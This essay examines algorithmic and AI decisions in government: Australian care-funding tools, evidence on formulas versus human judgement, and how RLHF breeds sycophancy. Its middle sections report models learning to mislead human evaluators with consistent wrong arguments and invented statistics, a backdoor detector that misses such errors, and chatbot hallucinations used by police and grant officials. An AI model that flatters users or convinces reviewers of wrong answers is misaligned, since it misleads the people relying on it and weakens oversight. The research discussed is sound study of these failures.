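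On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (Australian Greens, 2026), a press release from a party that co-sponsored the bill. The government opposed it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, instead promised a separate mechanism for contested results. When the Ombudsman reported in October, assessors still had no legal authority to replace a result. He recommended a law that would let officials do so when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent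 review of both algorithms to report in the first half of that year.

### I-CAN and disability funding

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, is moving in the same direction after an earlier failed attempt. In 2021 the agency that runs it proposed replacing caseworkers' evaluations with scores from a set of tests. According to *The Automated Welfare State*, the scores would also have assigned each person one of 400 template budgets. The agency wanted to make the process fairer, because applicants with a good collection of recent medical reports did better than those without one. Critics called the plan "robo-planning" and expected smaller, less suitable support packages. The government shelved the plan in July 2021.

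The new plan uses version 6 of I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. In *I-CANnot*, Weisenberger (2026) writes that it will help determine funding for 800,000 people, and that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed it. She relies on an anonymous tip and an independent researcher's submission to the Senate. She adds that the tool may legally count as a medical device, but that nobody had sought the medicines regulator's approval. The government calls I-CAN the gold standard.

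The researcher's submission concerned a bill that the Senate debated in August 2026. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that the bill largely kept the cuts in the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. Savings on that scale make it important to separate I-CAN's measurement of need from the budget attached to it. They do not make I-CAN a poor measure, but a government can use an accurate assessment and still set the amounts too low. The aged-care experience also suggests deciding, before the tool comes into use, who may depart from its results.

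### The evidence for formulas

The case for replacing human judgement is stronger than these examples suggest. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas in predicting outcomes such as success in training or relapse into crime. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but at most one study.

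Later research supported him. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies from psychology and medicine. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly outperformed experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts clearly outperformed formulas in 6% to 16%. This pattern held regardless of the experts' experience. Experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person, which counts against the view that a home visit reveals what a questionnaire misses.

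*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York City judges, who decide whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the judges are supposed to consider the risk that the person will not return to court. The researchers trained the algorithm on the records of defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and simulated its choices for a population of 758,027. At the judges' own jailing rate, the algorithm's choices would have reduced missed court appearances by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have used the algorithm to jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances.

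Such studies are difficult because nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Judges receive similar cases but differ in leniency, so the researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm pick which of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results. The algorithm still did better than the stricter judges. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court.

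People often judge similar cases differently. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company where two underwriters pricing the same case typically differed by 55%, though executives had expected about 10%. A formula gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, which protects people whose cases would otherwise have gone to an unusually strict official.

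Driving shows how large the benefit of replacing human judgement can be. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If that figure is right, insisting on a human driver for the sake of accountability would mean accepting many more injuries.

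This evidence gives limited support to the Arkansas and Australian tools. Meehl distinguished collecting information from combining it, and his argument was about combining it. The Australian department divides the work in the same way, with assessors using clinical judgement to fill in the questionnaire and the algorithm combining the answers. But the formulas in these studies predicted something that researchers could later check, such as whether a defendant came back to court. A care algorithm assigns an amount of help, and no later event shows that 32 hours was correct. An agency could check whether people at each level later had more falls, or went into hospital or residential care sooner than they should have. Without a test like this, the record of successful formulas gives little reason to trust a particular care formula, beyond the expectation that it will be consistent.

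Average accuracy can also conceal errors that fall mainly on one group. *The Automated Welfare State* cites a study of a Flemish tool that predicts long-term unemployment. Job seekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely than others to be wrongly classed as high-risk. This error may help people if it brings extra training, but it harms them if it brings extra obligations and penalties.

### The broken leg

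Meehl also gave the best-known example of when not to follow a formula. Suppose an equation based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the equation, even if it had been right about hundreds of other professors. Broken legs are so rare that the designer had no reason to include them, but in this case the injury outweighs every factor in the equation.

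A broken leg is a good reason to override a formula's prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because the injury is easy to verify and its effect on the trip is obvious without any psychological theory. An official's feeling that an applicant is different from the others has neither advantage, so the example justifies fewer overrides than defenders of discretion sometimes assume. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and lose more accuracy than they gain.

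In aged care, motor neurone disease is close to a real "broken leg" case, in which a person knows a decisive fact that a score gives too little weight to. The disease progressively paralyses people and usually kills them within a few years. A clinician who knows the diagnosis can be confident that someone who still manages most tasks today will soon need far more help, but a score based mainly on present abilities will lag behind. In his *Senate Speech* of March 2026, Senator Paul Scarr raised the case of a person with the disease who had sought more support through the Integrated Assessment Tool. The designers could add a rule for this disease, and probably should, but they cannot write rules in advance for every rare condition or family emergency.

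### Whether overrides help

Researchers can test whether officials recognise real exceptions, at least where the outcome becomes known. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The other 10% made decisions that were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm's. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking but uninformative events.

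*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers stayed longer after the companies adopted the test. Managers who more often hired against its recommendations got workers who left sooner. If these managers had been spotting talent that the test missed, their workers should have stayed longer.

Overrides look better when the score is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, and they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Recipients in Arkansas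 also faced a faulty system, and a nurse who could have questioned a sudden drop in hours might have exposed the diabetes error before a court did. Such checks are far from reliable, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence.

Officials may also override a score for reasons other than prediction. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in Virginia departed from risk scores partly to be lenient towards young defendants. The score counts youth against a defendant because it predicts reoffending, but many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy. A study that measures only reoffending would count the judges' leniency as an error.

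None of these studies covers home care, and the bail results depend on a reasonably good algorithm. Still, the studies are evidence against returning to unlimited discretion. They also give little support to Australia's rule that assessors may never change an ongoing level, because a minority of overrides rely on information that no questionnaire collects. An agency could permit an override when the assessor names a fact that the tool leaves out, records why it matters and accepts a later check of the outcome. The agency could then learn which kinds of override help, and add questions about the facts they commonly cite to the next version of the tool.

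### A right to a well-calibrated decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq concludes that there should be no general legal right to have a human decide one's case. He finds that none of the reasons he considers, including accuracy, the chance to take part and the wish for individual reasons, justifies one. Human officials also make mistakes, generalise about groups and often give reasons that do not reflect how they reached a decision. Huq would instead let people go to court to enforce a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

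In statistics, predictions are well calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. For example, about 30% of the defendants to whom an algorithm gives a 30% risk of missing court should miss it. Huq uses the term more broadly, so the proposed right also covers due process, privacy and discrimination. The proposal has the practical advantage of directing attention to the system, where one correction can help thousands of people, rather than just requiring a person to sign each result.

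But calibration is measured across a group. If the cinema equation gives 100 professors a 90% probability of going and 90 of them go, it is perfectly calibrated, even though the man with the broken leg is among the other ten. He needs someone with the power to treat his case as an exception, which better calibration of the same equation will not provide. The error matters little for a cinema trip, but when someone's home care depends on the result, it is reasonable to want both a tested formula and a person who can depart from it.

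Answerability is a separate issue, and it does not always require a human to decide each case. A Waymo car has no driver to question after a crash, but regulators can act against the company that runs the fleet. According to Fortune, California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. The cars had mishandled an unusual situation despite their excellent average performance, and the state restricted the company within days or weeks without having to find an individual to blame.

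Having a human make the decision does not guarantee accountability. Asylum judges in Miami wrote reasons for their decisions and faced appeals, but their grant rates still ranged from 5% to 88%.

The care tools do badly by Huq's own standard. Arkansas used a version of its algorithm that ignored diabetes and discovered the error through a lawsuit. Australia removed its assessors' power to change a funding level before anyone had established how often the levels were wrong. A person could object to both by asking the agency to show that its calculation works, without claiming a right to a human decision.

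## How AI answers persuade when nobody intends to mislead

A large language model usually gives an argument with its answer, in fluent prose and sometimes with sources, whereas a care algorithm produces only a number. Developers train language models partly on what readers approve of, and readers sometimes approve of wrong answers, even though having an argument to check ought to make mistakes easier to catch.

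### Training from human approval

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually train it further on example answers, and then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
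2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, and a larger gap between two scores means that people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer.
3. A training program adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the third step as an objective. In slightly different notation, the training program looks for the model π that maximises

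average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π, π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to question x, and the average is over π's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the original model, π₀. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The training objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has no term for truth. Truth affects the result only if the people rating answers prefer true ones, and they often do. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reports that GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, rose from about 29% to 59% after RLHF.

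People comparing answers may prefer a false one because they miss a mistake, share a misconception or like an answer for agreeing with the user. Training can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit. In an example with invented numbers, a user states a false belief, which the original model agrees with 20% of the time and corrects 80% of the time. When people compare the two kinds of answer, 60% prefer the one that agrees. The most common type of reward model then scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The best solution to the training objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

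| Weight of the penalty (λ) | How often the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

If raters favor answers that endorse the mistake by 60–40, training with a light penalty produces a model that almost always endorses it, even though nobody in the example wanted to mislead the user.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such a preference. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more likely to endorse the user's mistake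 on the questions where agreement scored higher, and more likely to correct it on the rest.

### Wrong answers that readers accept

Those scores came from software, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human readers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They describe it as the first systematic study of what they call unintended sophistry, in which a model gets better at convincing people that it is right without getting better at the task, although its developers wanted only correct answers.

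The researchers applied RLHF to two small language models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. For each task, people judged responses to 250 questions from before and after the training, without knowing which was which:

- The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage.
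- The ten programmers, all students with experience in the language, had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own.

Both groups earned more for correct judgements. A false positive here is a wrong answer that a person accepted as correct.

| | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| False positives before RLHF | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| False positives after RLHF | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Increase in percentage points | 24.1 | 18.3 |

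Approval of all answers, right and wrong, rose by 6.0 points for reading and 14.3 for programming, while correctness barely improved. A second model for the reading task, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots, gave similar results. In the formula for lasting errors, the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch, *d*, would fall from 59% to about 35% on the reading task. Nearly 60% more errors would then remain after review, for the same number of wrong answers.

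The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they were not trying less hard. The arguments had become harder to fault. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and it invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the programmers wrote.

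When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of approval, the models improved at the task and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed measure of success, not additional training itself, caused the misleading answers.

The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had been tested on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write bad code when given a trigger. It scored 99.3% at spotting the flawed programs, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. An improved version did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF model. This may be because the RLHF model had no hidden switch between good and bad behaviour for a detector to find, but the experiment does not establish that. It does show that a safety check that catches deliberate sabotage can miss convincing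 mistakes.

Both models were far weaker than current ones, and the study did not test people who had more time or more expertise. More time would probably have helped, at least with the reading questions, since the correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. But people in a busy office may realistically have only three minutes per answer.

### Sycophancy and accuracy

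On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to endorse whatever the user believed or felt. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ways the company had not intended. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal.

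According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trials rated it well. OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to check it, so the check had the same weakness as the training. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release.

Sycophancy has sources other than approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished products. Every base model shifted its answer towards a claim in the question, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user objected to a correct answer, base models mostly kept it, while every version with further training abandoned it more often. Developers had trained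 some of those versions only on example answers and not yet on preferences, so RLHF cannot fully explain even the tendency to abandon correct answers.

Training a model to persuade may also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the political persuasiveness of 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. The experiments instructed the models to persuade, but in nearly all conditions did not ask for falsehoods. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. That version was also 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than an older GPT-4o of the same estimated size, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower.

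Across the experiments, 81% of all claims were accurate, and the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many. They do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers explicitly told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness is not inevitable, since training on examples of persuasive conversations made some models more accurate without significantly changing their persuasiveness.

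*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn which assistants to trust. Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, discussed each answer with an assistant and could then change it. The researchers instructed some assistants always to argue for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

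The always-wrong assistants were following instructions to mislead, so the experiment cannot show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. It is better evidence that readers could not tell good advice from bad by the conversation alone. The questions were hard. Students in a pilot study got only 47% right, about the same as guessing, and people who know a subject should do better. But officials who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject are in a similar position to these readers, and they may never find out whether the answer was correct.

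### Citations and the judgement of 46 physicians

Developers often add citations so that readers can check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how such citations affect experts. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, answers a question about skin disease and shows the passages it used.

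In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA's answer was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases.

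The citations mattered most when the physician and CORA disagreed.

| | Physician saw no supporting citation | Physician saw at least one supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one, compared with two of 25 when no citation seemed to. A cited passage could be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to settle the question. Since no passage could establish a wrong answer, one that appeared to was more dangerous than none.

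The bottom row of the table contains only 48 decisions, and the figure of 34.8% has a 95% confidence interval from 17.2% to 52.6%. The link between citations and deference is also only an association, because the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations to answers. They relied on the physicians' own ratings of the citations, made after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already inclined to accept the answer may have read the cited passage more generously. A difficult question could also have made both the passage and the wrong answer look better.

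The gain in accuracy also needs caution. Every physician answered alone first and with CORA second, so part of the improvement could have come from thinking again. No group saw CORA's answers without citations. Still, the physicians made 110 corrections and 23 harmful changes, so a hospital that rejected such a system because of the harmful changes would also lose the corrections. It would be better to find out which citations mislead people by randomly pairing right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant or missing evidence, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

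CORA's developers added citations to make its answers easier to check, but the citations also seem to have made some wrong answers more convincing. This did not require anyone to deceive the physicians. CORA's errors came from its ordinary operation, whereas in some trials researchers deliberately give reviewers wrong advice.

### Whether unintended misleading is deception

Researchers disagree about what to call this. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986) distinguishes liars, who keep track of the truth so that they can lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true as long as it has the effect they want. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) applies this distinction to language models. It argues that the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, "hallucinations", wrongly suggests that the software is trying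 to perceive the world and failing.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured indifference to truth in models before and after RLHF, and reported that it emerges systematically from the training. "Indifference" describes the training objective well, because a false answer that people like gets as much reward as a true one. It fits the resulting behaviour less well, since GPT-4 became more truthful on one test after RLHF, and reward models scored the correction higher on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tried. Frankfurt was also describing an attitude, and whether language models have attitudes is disputed.

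Some definitions of deception do not require intent. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes Park and colleagues, who define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. Wen's reading model arguably meets this definition, because training for approval made its false answers more convincing. A person who believes a false answer is no better off because it was unintended, and this definition has the advantage of not requiring proof of what a machine or its developer was thinking.

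The broad definition has the disadvantage of grouping together problems with different remedies. If an agency's staff lie about their software, they can fix the problem by telling the truth. But Wen and colleagues could have been entirely honest and their readers would still have accepted the wrong answers. The test of removing deception depends on this distinction. Under the broad definition, removing the deception means removing the convincing false answer, so most of the harm disappears with it and the test can't be used to tell whether honesty would have been enough. If deception means deliberately causing a false belief, the harm remains after the deception is removed.

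"Persuasion" raises a similar problem because psychologists and political scientists usually define it as intentional, as *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes. Burtell and Woodside drop this requirement because a system can change people's beliefs without anyone planning it. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google had not wanted the chatbot to convince him of this and rejected his claim.

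El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish good influence from bad by how it works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. They define manipulative output by its likely effects, whereas an older definition they cite requires someone to influence another person "intentionally and covertly".

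This distinction is useful, but the researchers admit that it is hard to maintain in practice. CORA's wrong answers came with real passages from medical texts, which looks like rational persuasion, but physicians may have used the passages as a shortcut, mistaking relevance for proof. In the political experiments, instructing the models to provide facts also led them to make more false claims. Earlier studies of persuasion don't show how often models manipulate people because, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes, they did not count how often the models used manipulative techniques. For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, knowing whether the evidence establishes the conclusion is more useful than knowing whether the influence counts as manipulation.

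### Speech without a speaker

In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay in The Atlantic, MIT professor Deb Roy (2026) makes a different objection to chatbots. He argues that people's words carry weight because the speaker can suffer for them, through disapproval, legal penalties or a damaged reputation. These pressures work only on a continuing person whose future can get worse. With a language model, he says, "there is no such locus" (quoted in MIT News).

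Roy is right that nobody can punish the software, but the companies and people who use it can face consequences. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted, and then defended, court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI paid no damages over the sycophantic update, but users' complaints gave it a reason to withdraw the update within days.

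These cases contradict the claim that nobody faces consequences for a chatbot's words, but part of Roy's argument still holds. The consequences came after the words had already affected people, and they depended on someone noticing the error. The airline's customer could compare the chatbot's promise with the airline's refusal, the opposing lawyers could not find the invented decisions, and the flattery was obvious to many users. But Wen's readers accepted most of the wrong answers about the passages, and people who do not notice a mistake have no reason to complain or sue. Liability therefore gives companies a stronger reason to prevent obvious errors than convincing ones. The harm is even harder to trace when a police force or a grant agency uses a chatbot's answer in its own decision, because the person affected may see only the decision.

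## Two public decisions that relied on a chatbot's answers

In 2025 a British police force and a team of US officials each used a chatbot's answers in a decision about other people. In a report on public safety, the police included a football match that had never taken place. The US officials asked ChatGPT whether humanities projects were related to diversity, and cancelled grants when it answered yes. An official inspection and a lawsuit later revealed the chatbots' part in these decisions.

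### West Midlands Police and the invented match

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council has a safety advisory group, where the council, the police and other services discuss the risks of large events. West Midlands Police recommended that Maccabi fans get no tickets.

The chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales later examined how the force had made its case. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, gave his preliminary views in a letter to the home secretary on 14 January 2026. His staff had interviewed 20 people and reviewed recordings of the group's meetings. He sets out this order of events:

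- **1 October 2025:** An officer met Dutch police commanders online to discuss disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.
- **7 October:** The force briefed the advisory group orally, without major errors.
- **10 October:** The gold commander, who sets the strategy for a police operation, sent the group's chair a letter that exaggerated the Maccabi fans' part in the disorder.
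- **16 October:** The force gave a second oral briefing, which did not repeat the letter's errors. The group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi fans no tickets.
- **24 October:** The force gave the group a written report for what the chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". This report contained the invented match.

The report stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. That match never took place. One person from the force told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

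Anyone could have disproved the claim by looking up West Ham's results. At least five people or groups had an opportunity to do so:

- The staff member who researched the match. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police, is looking into this person's actions. According to the IOPC (2026), the staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to help keep it out of the briefings.
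- The silver commander, who plans the tactics for an operation and who prepared the report.
- The force's intelligence staff, whose job includes validating such material.
- The most senior level of the force, which approved the report.
- The advisory group. Its chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the group depended on the police to supply it.

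The intelligence staff did not catch the error because the force did not put some of the report's contents through the intelligence process or involve the commander responsible for intelligence in preparing it. Cooke blames a weak command structure. The force was also writing under public criticism of the ban, with only eight days between the two meetings.

Nothing in Cooke's account suggests that anyone examined the claim and found it convincing. The opponent and date probably looked too ordinary to check. The case is therefore better evidence that checks were missing than that fluent answers persuade people.

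### How much of the ban the invented match explains

The group advised zero tickets eight days before it received the report, so the report cannot have caused that advice. The report's errors could still have influenced it indirectly. Cooke thinks the commanders already had those errors in mind when they made their recommendation, but he does not say when the Copilot search took place. Even if the commanders knew of the supposed match by then, the sentence he quotes contains nothing about disorder there.

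Other errors in the report made the fans look much more dangerous. Cooke lists eight errors and traces only the invented match to AI. The table gives four of the others.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
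| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch report mentions one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The first of these errors may have been a mix-up. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with a match in Paris. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, affected how the force chose its recommendation and how strongly it argued for it. He found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent had influenced the officers.

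Cooke also accepts that there was significant disorder in Amsterdam and that the Birmingham match was high-risk, partly because of expected protests. An accurate report might have led to the same advice. If the report had omitted the invented match but was otherwise unchanged, the ban would almost certainly have stayed in place.

The written report harmed the reconsideration more than the original decision. A reconsideration should give people a chance to correct a mistake, but the group received less reliable evidence on 24 October than it had heard on 16 October. One officer said the force drew its main media messages from the report, so the errors also reached the public.

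The 24 October briefing came too late to inform the advice the group gave on 16 October, although it may have helped keep the ban in place. The IOPC says the briefing "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", but Cooke's dates are more reliable on this point because his staff reviewed recordings of the earlier briefings.

### The denials that the force had used AI

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee on 6 January 2026. The account of the Copilot search contradicts him, but Cooke does not say whether Guildford knew about the search. If he did not, his answers were wrong but not deceptive.

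The denial to Parliament came two months after the match, so it could not have contributed to the ban. It did affect accountability, because a parliamentary committee asked the head of the force to explain its conduct and received an answer that appears to have been false.

The IOPC opened its investigation in January 2026 and gave an update on 26 August. It was investigating Guildford, who had left his post by then, for possible gross misconduct, along with a senior officer and the staff member who allegedly used the AI searches. It was also investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It had not decided whether anyone should face disciplinary proceedings.

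Guildford faces an allegation that he may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The update lists no allegation about what he told Parliament. An officer can therefore face consequences for failing to check a claim even if nobody proves that he lied.

### How ChatGPT classified humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public education. In early April 2025, officials cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. The fullest account is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), written by the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits.

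The agency normally sends applications to panels of experts. Its staff then make recommendations, a national council reviews them, and the agency's chair decides. The agency had very rarely cancelled grants. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations in about two decades, and the examples he remembered involved people who had broken the terms of their grant.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose term for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. NEH staff responded by rating grants from the Biden years as high, medium or low for DEI, or as "N/A" if they saw no connection. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new team in the president's office. Neither had worked in government, managed grants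 or assessed humanities research before.

Fox used ChatGPT to look for DEI in the grants that staff had marked "N/A". The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief by organisations that sued the government, describes how Fox submitted 1,162 project descriptions, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond factually in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation.

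Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how the model understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications, so the classification ignored everything the expert panels had considered. The words "at all" also set a very low bar, since most work in the humanities concerns some group's history or culture. ChatGPT connected all of these projects with DEI:

- restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture
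- preserving recordings of Boston Pops concerts, because sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion
- publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, because this would help people understand Roman history and law.

ChatGPT's answers were also inconsistent. It answered "Yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature.

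McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. Language models tend to agree with their users, but nobody tested whether this happened here. The question's vagueness is a simpler explanation. Asking the question again with a definition of DEI, and without the words "at all", would help to distinguish these explanations.

### From a label to a cancelled grant

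Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". He combined these grants with the ones staff had flagged into a list of 1,057. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the list without learning that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations.

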